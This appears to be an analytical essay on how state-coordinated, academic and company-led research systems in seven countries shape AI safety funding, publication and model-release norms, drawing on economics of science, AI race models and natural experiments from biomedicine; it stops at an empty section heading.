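# How national research institutions shape AI safety research and release norms

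## How AI research is organised and what is being compared

Governments, universities and companies do research on artificial intelligence, and countries differ in how they divide the work. In some, ministries set priorities and coordinate laboratories and firms. In others, universities and open research communities take the lead, and scientists compete for grants by submitting proposals that other scientists judge. These differences could matter for safety, because funders influence how much research goes into keeping AI systems under control, and those who run laboratories influence what outsiders learn about the results.

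Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers robustness (whether a system keeps behaving well under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous abilities, and protection against misuse. A release norm is an expectation shared by developers, but not required by law, about what to test, document or withhold when they make a model available. How a country organises research might affect how much money alignment research receives, whether safety results reach the public, and which release norms developers follow.

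### Two models and the companies

Four questions tell the main models apart: who chooses the research topic, who pays, who decides on publication, and who decides on release.

In the state-coordinated model, or industrial-policy model, government steers laboratories, companies and funding towards national goals. Ministries set research priorities, at least in outline, and funding comes from public budgets, state investment funds and state-owned companies. Officials can attach conditions to publication and require developers to pass a check before release.

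In the academic model, researchers in universities and open communities choose their own questions. Grant agencies fund the work after other scientists in the field have judged the proposals, which is known as peer review. Researchers decide when to publish, and they usually publish their work because their careers depend on it. A university group that trains a model also decides whether to put it online, within its funder's terms.

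Neither description fits the companies that produce most advanced models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counted 95 notable models for 2025, using a list hand-picked by the research group Epoch AI. Companies produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. The list is selective, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but no plausible correction would put universities back ahead of companies.

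Company-led research is a third form, in which a firm can answer all four questions itself. Managers choose topics with products in mind, investors and customers pay, and the firm decides what to publish and what to release. Officials who want to steer the most advanced AI must buy from firms, invest in them, persuade them or regulate them, because few ministries have a comparable model of their own. University researchers who want to study the strongest systems need access from the developer, and that access is often partial. Developers kept back the training code for 80 of the 95 models, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

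Funding follows the same pattern. Stanford HAI estimates that US public spending on AI contracts and grants totalled about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, while US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The figures measure different things, since private investment also covers offices and advertising, but the gap is wide enough to remain after substantial adjustment.

### Seven countries, all of them mixtures

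The table gives rough answers for seven countries.

| Country | Who chooses topics | Who pays | Who decides on publication | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | State plans set priorities; companies choose their own projects | Private investors, state funds, state-owned companies | Companies; universities under state direction | Companies, after a government filing for public chatbots |
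| United States | Companies; researchers; increasingly the White House | Mostly private investors; federal grants and contracts | Companies; researchers, under funders' access rules | Companies, with voluntary federal testing and some direct federal pressure |
| United Kingdom | Researchers for open grants; ministers for priority programmes | Public research funders; companies | Researchers; companies | Companies; a state institute tests some models |
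| Canada | Researchers, within a federal AI strategy | Federal and provincial government; companies | Researchers; companies | Companies and research groups |
| France | Researchers and national research bodies, within a state AI plan | Government; private investors | Researchers; companies | Companies and research groups, under EU law |
| Switzerland | Mostly researchers | Federal and cantonal government; companies | Researchers; companies | Universities and companies |
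| Singapore | A national AI programme; university researchers | Government; companies | Researchers; companies | The national programme for its own models; companies |

China comes closest to the state-coordinated model. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes a Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 that binds government bodies nationwide, and a ¥60 billion national AI fund with capital from state-owned enterprises. It also describes a filing system that requires developers of public chatbots to document their training data and test their models on sensitive prompts before launch.

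Private firms make most of China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that DeepSeek, the best known of these developers, grew out of a hedge fund and received little or no direct state support. Its rival Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University and has taken money from both technology companies and state bodies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also releases models, is a non-profit laboratory. According to the paper, the government helped open-weight developers mostly by creating good conditions, including a large supply of trained engineers and public research funding, and much less through direct subsidies.

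Companies dominate AI research in the United States, which usually serves as the contrasting case, but the federal government has begun to set research goals of its own. The Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, started with an executive order in November 2025. By July 2026 it had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and more than 15 participating agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Officials named the challenges, which range from childhood cancer to weapons components, but universities and firms do much of the work. Skinner, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, counted 142 universities and 157 companies among 342 participating institutions. None of the eighteen challenges in the announcement concerns the safety of AI systems themselves.

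American grant-making has also changed. Previously, according to the American Institute of Physics, outside experts advised on proposals to the National Science Foundation and a career civil servant generally made the final decision. Under a 2025 executive order, agencies may still use peer review, but only as advice that they should not treat as "de facto binding".

The Haldane principle, Britain's name for the academic ideal, holds that researchers, not politicians, should decide how to spend research funds. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder, has £38.6 billion for the four years to 2030. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* assigns £14.5 billion to curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion to government priorities, and the rest to companies, infrastructure and skills. These totals clearly favour the academic model, but the balance is less clear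 for AI. The government-priorities budget includes £1.13 billion for AI, almost as much as the £1.17 billion that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council will have for researchers' own proposals across all its subjects.

British commentators disagree about how to describe the new system. In a speech covered in Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025), the science secretary, Liz Kendall, denied any breach of the Haldane principle and said people had come to misread it as a ban on strategic direction. Richard Jones, an innovation-policy scholar at Manchester, called the system "much more hands-on, state-led" in Times Higher Education's *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*. They can both be right, because the state could take a much larger role without breaching the principle.

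The other four countries combine these organisational models in different ways. Canada's federal government supports three AI institutes, in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, that work closely with universities. France's best-known developer, Mistral, is a private company. Swiss public universities have trained a fully open model, Apertus. Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its flagship language model on Qwen3, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. Qwen3 comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so Singapore's state programme depends on a foreign private firm's release decision.

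### What to measure

The natural measure of alignment funding is the total that funders have awarded to alignment projects. Grant databases record awards, but somebody has to decide which projects count. UKRI lists £1.58 billion for AI across two of its budgets and gives no separate figure for alignment or safety, so a researcher would have to read the project descriptions. UKRI also treats its published budgets as a guide to planned spending that may not match the final accounts. Grant records leave out alignment work that companies fund in-house.

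Researchers can compare publication by counting safety papers by topic and by the authors' institutions. They must decide how to count papers by international teams. Stanford HAI faces the same choice with notable models, and credits each one to every country where one of its authors works, so a joint project can count more than once. A more serious weakness is that these counts omit unpublished results. Two laboratories with ten safety papers each look identical, even if one has withheld many other results. Published results can also be hard to compare. In a passage that AI News quotes from the AI Index, companies' safety tests are "rarely disclosed using a common, externally comparable set of benchmarks".

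The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model release as a range of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next levels are chatbots and programming interfaces, which let users send requests to a model that stays on computers the provider controls.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. With weights alone, safety researchers can probe and alter a model, but they need the data and code to trace how training produced a particular behaviour. Open weights also carry a risk, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

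Staged release means making a model available in steps, with testing or limited access before wider access. This gives the developer a chance to find faults while it can still fix or withdraw the model. A staged release can end in open weights, but the developer cannot withdraw the model once the weights are published.

One can check each release for practices such as testing for dangerous abilities, publishing documentation and limiting access at the start. Whether good practice appears to be spreading depends on which practice is measured. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, meaning a document on how the developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. They treat this as a sign that industry commitments have expanded. But over roughly the same period, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which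 grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, as Fudan University noted in a commentary on the AI Index.

Legal differences make the comparison harder still. A developer that tests a chatbot before launch in China may simply be obeying the filing rules, and part of the test is whether the answers fit official political values. A developer that runs a safety test in a country without such a rule is following a norm, but the two tests can look alike in a spreadsheet. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight models that covers the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

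### Few countries and many differences

If the more state-coordinated countries turned out to fund less alignment research, that would be weak evidence that coordination was the cause, even on generous assumptions, because the comparison covers only seven countries.

If three of the seven countries count as state-coordinated and four as academic, there are 35 ways to choose which three are state-coordinated. Even if the labels had nothing to do with funding, the state-coordinated countries would fill the bottom three places by chance 1 time in 35, or about 3% of the time. If the third-lowest and fourth-lowest countries traded places, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would double to 2 in 35, or nearly 6%. One disputed grant programme could cause the swap, as could a decision to move Britain from one group to the other.

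The seven countries also differ in wealth, size, language, access to advanced chips, and whether they are home to large AI companies. Just four yes-or-no differences make sixteen possible combinations, so most combinations will have no country in them. No other country resembles China in everything except how it organises research.

Policy also changes faster than research, so a safety paper from 2026 may come from a grant awarded under rules that no longer apply. Budget categories can change too. UKRI has reorganised its own, and warns that its new allocations therefore cannot be compared directly with earlier budgets.

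More data would not solve the remaining problem, which is that these institutions were not assigned at random. Jernite and colleagues argue that market structure strongly influences industrial policy. In their account, governments tend to follow the industry and offer open-ended support when a few dominant firms lead an uncertain technology, but have more scope to coordinate when there are many developers with less capital. As of September 2026, they count six US developers with models of at least 500 billion parameters, and two of the six have open-weight models of that size. They count twelve such developers in China, all of which have released at least one open-weight model of that size.

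Those numbers do not establish that state coordination affects release, because market structure may have shaped both the government's policy and firms' release decisions. The two would then go together even if the policy had no effect. In a crowded market, a small firm has its own reason to release weights, since free downloads attract users. US limits on chip exports gave Chinese developers a further reason to share techniques and economise on computing. Public funding for alignment research is similarly hard to interpret. A small budget could mean neglect, or it could mean that the government sees less need to pay for the research because its largest developers already run well-funded alignment teams.

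## What theory predicts about funding and openness

Theory can suggest what to look for when comparing the seven countries. Economists have argued since the 1950s about who should pay for research, and writers on AI have added arguments about races between developers and the risks of publishing. Most of the economics concerns science in general, so applying it to AI safety requires extra assumptions, some of which are shaky.

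### Knowledge that rivals can use

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that companies will not pay for much basic research, so government must pay for most of it. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the argument to research in general. Research is risky, and insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. Rivals can copy the results, so the firm that paid keeps only part of the benefit. Sharing existing knowledge costs almost nothing, so any price that rewards the inventor will exclude some people who could have used it. Arrow expected the worst shortfall in basic research, because its results are mostly used in other people's research.

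Knowledge is hard to sell. As Arrow pointed out, buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in a common training method would have trouble describing the discovery to a customer without giving it away.

Suppose a safety result costs 3 to produce and is worth 1 to each of ten laboratories. The total benefit of 10 exceeds the cost, but no laboratory will produce the result alone, because it would spend 3 to gain 1. A government with four of the laboratories on its territory would gain 4, so it would fund the work itself. A government with two would gain only 2, so it needs partners. Two such governments could pay 1.5 each and come out 0.5 ahead, which is the logic of pooled international grants. With three such governments, each would prefer that the other two pay, and if all three wait, the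 result is never produced.

In this example, it makes no difference whether the government orders a state laboratory to do the work or gives a university a grant. The argument therefore supports public money under both the state-coordinated and the academic model. The countries differ in how much of the benefit falls inside their borders.

This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that each laboratory gains only 1. Alignment research often improves products, since customers prefer a model that does what they ask. If one laboratory gained 4 from the result, it would pay for the work itself, and the others might learn from it for free. The theory therefore predicts a shortage only of safety research with little private payoff, which may be a small or large part of the field.

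Arrow also left open how much a government should spend. He suggested looking at the returns on past research and adjusting from there, though he admitted that those returns are hard to calculate. The returns on alignment research are even harder to calculate, because the main one might be a disaster that never happened. The economics chapter of the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing research, covers serious theoretical objections to public funding but reaffirms the presumption that markets alone would spend too little on research.

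In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his early work but no longer thought it was enough to explain universities as a response to market failure. That seems right. Universities and ministries do not necessarily do a job well just because companies do it badly, so each needs a separate account of how it works.

### Credit for being first

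*Toward a New Economics of Science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) argues that academic scientists disclose their results out of self-interest as well as principle. They compete for reputation, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first, and they can only claim to be first by publishing.

*On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996) explains why most of the credit for a discovery goes to the scientist who makes it first. A funder cannot see how hard a scientist works, or tell laziness from bad luck, so it rewards results that other scientists can check. It cannot easily reward second place, because a runner-up could copy the winner's result and claim to have nearly reached it. Few people could live on such an uncertain income, so scientists also receive a fixed salary, usually for teaching.

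Companies profit from knowledge that rivals lack, but many of their scientists would like to publish. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) treats publication by firms as the outcome of this tension. A company may let its scientists publish to keep them happy, so company secrecy is a matter of degree. It can also be temporary. Barba Navaretti and colleagues recount how Bell Laboratories hid the transistor for about seven months while it prepared patents, and then let the inventors publish.

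Theory predicts that universities will publish a larger share of their safety results than companies do, but that their incentive to publish will depend on the kind of result. Scientists get little credit for failure, even on hard problems, so a university group has little incentive to write up an alignment method that did not work, even if the paper would save other laboratories months of effort. It also has little incentive to repeat another group's safety test. Researchers may also withhold partial results for fear that a competitor will complete the work first. Dasgupta and David concluded that the reputation system adds to reliable knowledge fairly well overall, but that competition to be first causes many specific inefficiencies.

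Barba Navaretti and colleagues group secret military laboratories with commercial research, even though taxpayers fund them, and group government laboratories that publish, such as agricultural stations, with universities. Public money alone therefore gives no reason to expect openness from a state-coordinated system. Predicting openness would also require knowing what the ministry wants to do with the results.

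Academic openness can also weaken. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, but he later admitted he was wrong. A 1980 US law encouraged universities to patent publicly funded research, and many did. Nelson was also worried that the company Myriad Genetics had used patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to restrict other people's research on them. If universities start to see AI safety tools as a source of income, the reputation argument will be weaker.

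### When research belongs in a university

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, compare universities and firms by who controls the work rather than by whether results are published. In their model, a university lets scientists choose their own approach, while a firm tells them what to do. Scientists value this freedom and accept lower pay to have it, but they may choose work that interests them and has no practical use.

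The condition for choosing between them comes from a model in which research proceeds in stages, and each stage must succeed before the next can begin. Let V be the value of completing the current stage, and p the chance of success if a scientist takes the practical approach. Scientists prefer that approach with probability α, and the academic salary is R. Having to follow the approach they like less is a burden that scientists value at z.

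A firm always imposes the practical approach, which the scientist will dislike with probability 1 − α. It must therefore pay R + (1 − α)z, and its expected gain is:

pV − R − (1 − α)z

A university pays only R, but its scientists take the practical approach only some of the time. Its expected gain is:

αpV − R

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the firm does better when (1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z. The common factor cancels, leaving pV > z, the condition that Aghion and colleagues reach. When pV is less than z, the stage belongs in a university, provided it is worth doing at all. α drops out because, when scientists are more practical by inclination, the firm's gain from directing them and the extra pay they require for being directed fall in the same proportion.

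With an academic salary of $100,000, a burden of $150,000, an 80% chance that scientists prefer the practical approach, and a 10% chance of success, the firm must pay $130,000. The switch comes when completing the stage is worth $1.5 million.

| Value of completing the stage | Firm's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | −$10,000 | −$4,000 |
| $1.28 million | −$2,000 | $2,400 |
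| $1.4 million | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| $5 million | $370,000 | $300,000 |

Early stages have low value because much can still go wrong before anyone earns money. Aghion and colleagues prove that in their model the university stages always come first, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage.

One weakness is that αz must be greater than R for a university to support work that a firm would have to drop. In the table, the university can do this only in a narrow band, between $1.25 million and $1.3 million. The 30% pay gap is plausible, since Aghion and colleagues cite a study of job offers to new biology PhDs that found gaps of roughly 20% to 30%. With gaps that size, αz exceeds R only if scientists would choose the practical approach at least 77% to 83% of the time anyway.

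Aghion and colleagues give several reasons why the observed gap understates the advantage of universities. Some scientists would refuse a company job at any salary, so they never appear in such a study. Firms also have to pay for supervisors. When Aghion and colleagues let the number of scientists vary, moving a project to a firm too early can substantially reduce its chance of success. In their eight-stage example, which treats academic labour as free, the best plan keeps the first three stages in a university and succeeds 7.8% of the time. If a firm takes over after the first stage, it hires only about two scientists for the second, and the overall chance of success falls to 4.4%.

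Universities have a further advantage because their scientists can ignore the practical approach, and in doing so they sometimes open up a new line of research. A firm would leave that line alone because the payoff is too distant. Counting these new lines raises the value a project should reach before it leaves the university. It also yields a prediction about variety. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later tested related predictions with data on mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*.

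The model does not include a government ministry. A state laboratory that assigns topics would resemble the model's firm, since its scientists lose the same freedom, and a state that funds open grants would resemble the university. But a ministry can consider public benefits that a firm would ignore. This matters for safety work that is close to practical use but unprofitable, such as turning a known method for detecting dangerous AI abilities into a routine test, which academics may also find dull. If directed public research has an advantage anywhere in AI safety, it is likely to be in this kind of work.

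The model also assumes an unlimited supply of scientists at a given outside wage, but leading AI researchers are scarce, and companies bid against each other for them. Once that bidding raises the wage a university must match, employing researchers with academic freedom is no longer cheap.

### Steering and racing

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews the standard arguments for and against industrial policy. The arguments in favour start from problems that firms cannot fix alone. One is the spillover that Arrow described. Another is coordination, since a company may see no point in adopting a common safety test unless its competitors use it too, and a government can get them all to adopt it together. Governments can also supply things that many firms need but none would build for the rest, such as a shared testing facility.

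Critics reply that officials know less than firms about which projects will work, and that companies lobby for help they do not need. Juhász and colleagues find that recent research on industrial policy is more positive on the whole than earlier work, which is a reason not to assume that governments always choose badly. But this research is weak evidence about safety, because a policy can build an industry without making its products safer. Steering gives a country more of what its government asks for, and the challenges announced for the American Genesis Mission show how easily a government can leave safety out of its request.

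A government may also ask for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on precautions to win. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

A race between two teams shows how enmity can reduce caution. Each team picks a level of caution between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its system is safe if it wins, and each unit of caution reduces its speed by one unit. Both teams value a disaster at 0. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead and chooses caution s. Its rival can overtake by choosing caution slightly below s − 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − 0.2.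 If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The rival does better by overtaking when es is greater than 0.2, so the leader must keep its caution at or below 0.2/e to avoid being overtaken.

With the same skill and lead, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 when enmity is mild (0.25), 0.4 when it is 0.5, and only 0.2 when it is complete. Complete enmity means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

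State coordination could make reckless model releases more or less likely. A government could reduce the risk by merging two domestic teams, which would leave fewer competitors, or raise it by telling its developers to beat another country at all costs, which would add enmity. The theory therefore does not simply predict that state-coordinated countries release models more recklessly. It does suggest watching the size of the lead and how governments talk about their rivals.

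In this model, the race happens once and the winner takes everything. Developers today release new AI models every few months, and a developer that ships a faulty product can lose customers to a more careful competitor. The race model leaves out this commercial reason for caution. The reason applies less to the case Armstrong and colleagues had in mind, a system so powerful that the first one built decides the outcome.

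### Openness about what?

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that danger rises when teams know more about each other, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much caution to give up. This result concerns information about who is ahead, so it isn't an argument against publishing research on how to make models safer.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. He expected openness about source code, scientific advances and perhaps capabilities to have mostly good effects in the short run, but thought it could later bring competitors closer together, until no leader had time to spare for precautions. That fits the two-team race, where a smaller lead means less caution. The distinction is hard to apply because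 some research belongs in both categories. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety result and also makes a better product.

Publication can help criminals as well as competitors. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when a published result is more useful to attackers than to defenders. They considered, among other factors, whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and whether an adequate defence exists. They warned AI researchers against simply adopting the conclusions of computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders.

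Another calculation with invented numbers shows why publishing a finding can either reduce or increase harm. Suppose attackers could use the finding to do 10 units of harm, and there is a 60% chance that they will discover it without help. If nobody publishes it or warns defenders, the expected harm is 6. Publishing ensures that attackers learn of the finding, but it also lets defenders prevent some of the harm. The expected harm falls to 1 if defenders can prevent 90% of it, but rises to 9 if they can prevent only 10%. In this example, publishing is better when defenders can prevent more than 40% of the harm, which equals the chance that attackers would have missed the finding.

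Software companies can often reach the high figure by releasing a fix. It is harder to see what the fix would be for a method of writing persuasive lies. Flaws in open-weight models are similarly hard to fix after release.

In this example, telling only the defenders would result in less expected harm than either choice, as long as nobody leaks. The expected harm would be 0.6 if the defenders could prevent 90% of the harm, and 5.4 if they could prevent 10%. A government body that developers trust might be well placed to pass on such warnings, but its work would look like secrecy from the outside. A state institute that publishes few papers could therefore be hiding its results, or giving them to the people who can act on them.

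### How much would be worth spending

These arguments don't show whether present budgets are too small by a little or by a factor of a hundred. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to estimate the right amount. He began with the value governments already place on small reductions in the risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. If the risk is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of national income every year. In most versions of his full model, the best amount was at least 1% of national income, even with no weight on future generations.

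One per cent of US output is roughly $300 billion a year, slightly more than Stanford HAI's estimate of all US private investment in AI in 2025. The conclusion depends heavily on how large the risk is and on whether spending reduces it. Jones starts from the value of removing the risk, but ineffective research would not reduce it. The field might also struggle to use such a sum well, because few people have the relevant training.

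His approach changes the lesson of the ten laboratories. Suppose a programme costing $1 billion lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, the reduction would be worth about $9 billion to Switzerland's nine million people alone. A small country would then have good reason to pay without waiting for partners. If small countries do not pay, the reason may be less free riding than doubt about the danger or about whether the research would help.

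### Predictions for the evidence to test

The theories lead to the following expectations about funding, publication and release. Some of them conflict, which makes them more useful as tests.

1. Governments with more AI laboratories on their territory spend more of their own money on shared safety research, and smaller countries rely more on joint funding. If small countries pay readily on their own, the public-good argument is missing something.
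2. Companies pay for alignment research that improves their products. Public and charitable funders account for a larger share of work that is far from any product or equally useful to every developer.
3. In state-coordinated systems, alignment funding rises quickly when the government names safety as a goal and stays low when it does not. Under open grants it changes more slowly and covers a wider range of ideas.
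4. University researchers publish a larger share of their safety results than companies do, and publish them sooner. Failed methods and repeated tests remain scarce even in universities.
5. Publicly funded laboratories differ widely in openness, and their rules on disclosure predict what they publish better than the source of their money does.
6. Developers and institutes publish methods for making models safer more readily than findings that would help an attacker. They share the latter privately, if at all.
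7. Developers test less before release when a rival is close behind, and less still when their government describes the contest as one that it cannot afford to lose. Commercial damage from faulty models would push the other way.
8. University groups release data and code along with their weights more often than companies do, because other researchers' use of the work brings them credit. State-steered developers release openly when the government wants wide adoption and hold models back when it is more worried about security.

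## Natural experiments on public funding and openness in science

The best test of these predictions would be to assign grants or institutions at random and compare the results, but nobody appears to have done this in AI safety. The field does have randomised trials on other questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, proposes standards for trials of how AI systems affect human performance. A funder could run a trial of grants at little extra cost. With 100 good proposals and money for 60, it could fund the best 30 outright, draw lots for the other 30 places, and follow the winners and losers of the draw for several years.

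For now, the closest causal evidence comes from other fields, mostly biomedicine. Economists studying these fields look for natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a sudden budget cut, affects some researchers but not other, similar ones. They then compare how the two groups change. Suppose citations to one set of papers rise by 56% after a rule change, while citations to similar papers outside the rule rise by 20%. The estimated effect is 1.56 divided by 1.20, or a 30% increase. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event.

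### Opening access to patented mice

Biologists study many human diseases in genetically engineered mice. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled patents on two important methods: Onco, which makes mice prone to cancer, and Cre-lox, which can switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. According to an early draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), DuPont's licence required researchers to report their progress to the company every year, accept limits on sharing mice with colleagues, and give DuPont a claim on revenue from any commercial use of their work. Developing a new mouse instead took at least 18 months.

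After years of complaints from scientists, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. The agreements let academics get the mice by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Mice with natural mutations and "knock-out" mice served as the comparison group because nothing changed for them. The University of Utah had never enforced its patent on the knock-out method.

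Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations give a rough record of who used each mouse and for what. The agreements covered 130 of the 2,171 mice in the sample. In lecture slides for *Économie de la science*, Aghion (2016) reports that the agreements raised annual citations by 30%, with an increase of 22% in the early years and 43% later. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations from senior authors who had never cited the mouse rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users was too small to distinguish from chance. Research also went in new directions, with 26% more keywords that had never appeared in connection with that mouse.

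The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 2008 draft used a different sample of mice and found a 21% increase. When the analysis in Aghion's slides allows the two groups to follow different trends, the initial increase shrinks to about 15%, though the effect then grows by roughly 5% a year. The separate estimate for Cre-lox, a 47% increase, is based on only 28 mice.

Open access could in principle discourage people from making new research tools. In the published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no reduction in the creation of new engineered mice. But DuPont and Harvard had already invented the underlying methods, so the study can't show whether a company that expected such an agreement would have paid to develop them.

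Model weights and training data are the nearest equivalent in AI safety. If the result carries over, opening access to them would mainly bring in new research groups with different questions. That variety would help alignment research, where nobody knows which methods will work.

The benefit of releasing a model's weights would depend on how restricted access was beforehand. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and Murray and colleagues found that opening access to them led to more basic research. Many laboratories could already get Onco mice, at some legal risk, and the agreement covering those mice led to more applied research. For a researcher who wants to study a model's internal workings, a model available only through a chatbot is restricted much as Cre-lox mice were before 1998. A researcher who only needs to send the model test questions already has most of what they need and would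 gain less from the weights.

### When federal money disappears

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to university scientists after a sudden cut in federal funding for their specialty. The US government funds research through hundreds of narrow programmes, such as one for cardiovascular disease. The team identified 61 programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later recovered. Interviews and case studies suggested that these cuts typically happened because officials had decided to spend more on another programme, so they had little to do with how promising the research was.

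The data cover 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017. About 1,300 people had received more than half of their funding from a programme that was about to shrink. The comparison group was 16,700 people who relied on programmes that never had such a cut. Programme budgets recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed down longer.

| Outcome for affected researchers | Estimated change |
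|---|---|
| Federal funding | −28% |
| Total funding | −14% |
| Private funding, in fields that already had some | +29% |
| Number of publications | −15% |
| Publications in basic research | −26% |
| Publications later cited by patents | +29% |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of founding a high-tech company in a given year | −80% |

Patents and start-ups are rare, so the large percentages in the last two rows come from small numbers. The average chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year was only 0.23%. The additional patents tended to have few citations, and private firms were more likely to own them. Over 40% of the firm-owned patents belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance. Babina and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the funding terms. Federal grants usually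 leave researchers free to publish or commercialise their results, while corporate contracts give the sponsor broad rights.

Several checks support a causal interpretation. The effects were larger for people whose grants were at least two years old, who needed new money sooner. Patenting and start-up formation across the related industries did not change, though they probably would have if the science itself had become less promising. The weakest result is the 15% fall in publications, which is not statistically significant after allowing for shocks shared within a department or funding programme. The declines in basic research, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals remain significant.

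The study suggests that cuts in public grants would push university alignment researchers towards companies, and that less of their work would then be open. If the aim is public knowledge, this evidence suggests that corporate money is a poor substitute for public grants. Governments may still find such cuts tempting when companies are already spending heavily. In 2004, for example, the US government cut the university computer science budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, and one reason it gave was that corporate funding had grown.

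The terms attached to the money may matter more than who provides it. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute, combines public, charitable and corporate money. The institute put the project's total funding at £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants, and OpenAI has announced a $7.5 million contribution. A company that gives through a pooled fund does not need a contract with each researcher, so it may have less control over the results than the sponsors in the American study. That study also counted some non-profit money as private, so it is a poor guide to what happens when charities replace government as funders.

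The study's publication data also cover only biomedical journals, so they would miss most of a computer scientist's work. Patents are a less natural measure of corporate control in AI, where a company can keep a method secret or restrict access to its model. Job moves may be more informative. The cuts made researchers about 30% less likely to work at a university, and AI companies can offer much higher salaries than most biologists could expect.

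### Long grants and room to fail

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied how the terms of a grant affect the research. As MIT News explains, they compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American non-profit, with scientists who held the NIH's standard R01 grants. HHMI funds people instead of projects. It appointed the investigators in the study for renewable five-year terms, let them change direction, and was fairly forgiving at the first review. An R01 grant pays for a project the scientist has described in advance and is hard to renew without results.

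The study followed 73 investigators whom HHMI chose between 1993 and 1995. The main comparison group was NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, weighted so that their earlier records resembled those of the HHMI group. The HHMI investigators published about 40% more papers, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before their appointment. More papers at both extremes is what one would expect from scientists who take bigger risks.

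This study provides the weakest causal evidence of the four, because no outside event determined who got the funding. HHMI picks scientists it expects to do well, and its judges may notice talent that does not yet show in a publication record. Its investigators also get generous funding and prestige, so tolerance of failure may explain only part of the difference.

Even heavily discounted, the result is relevant to alignment. If most of the value comes from a few important ideas, a funder should accept more failed projects to get them. Slate argued similarly that researchers in general should have some years before anyone judges their success. But a five-year grant is poorly suited to testing a model that its developer may replace within months. HHMI also chose people who already had strong records, and a young field has fewer of them.

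The study provides little evidence on whether a state-coordinated or an academic system is better, because both groups were academics. The less successful group held the peer-reviewed project grants typical of the academic model. Either a ministry or an independent research council could offer long, flexible appointments or require quarterly milestones.

### When a target changes the label

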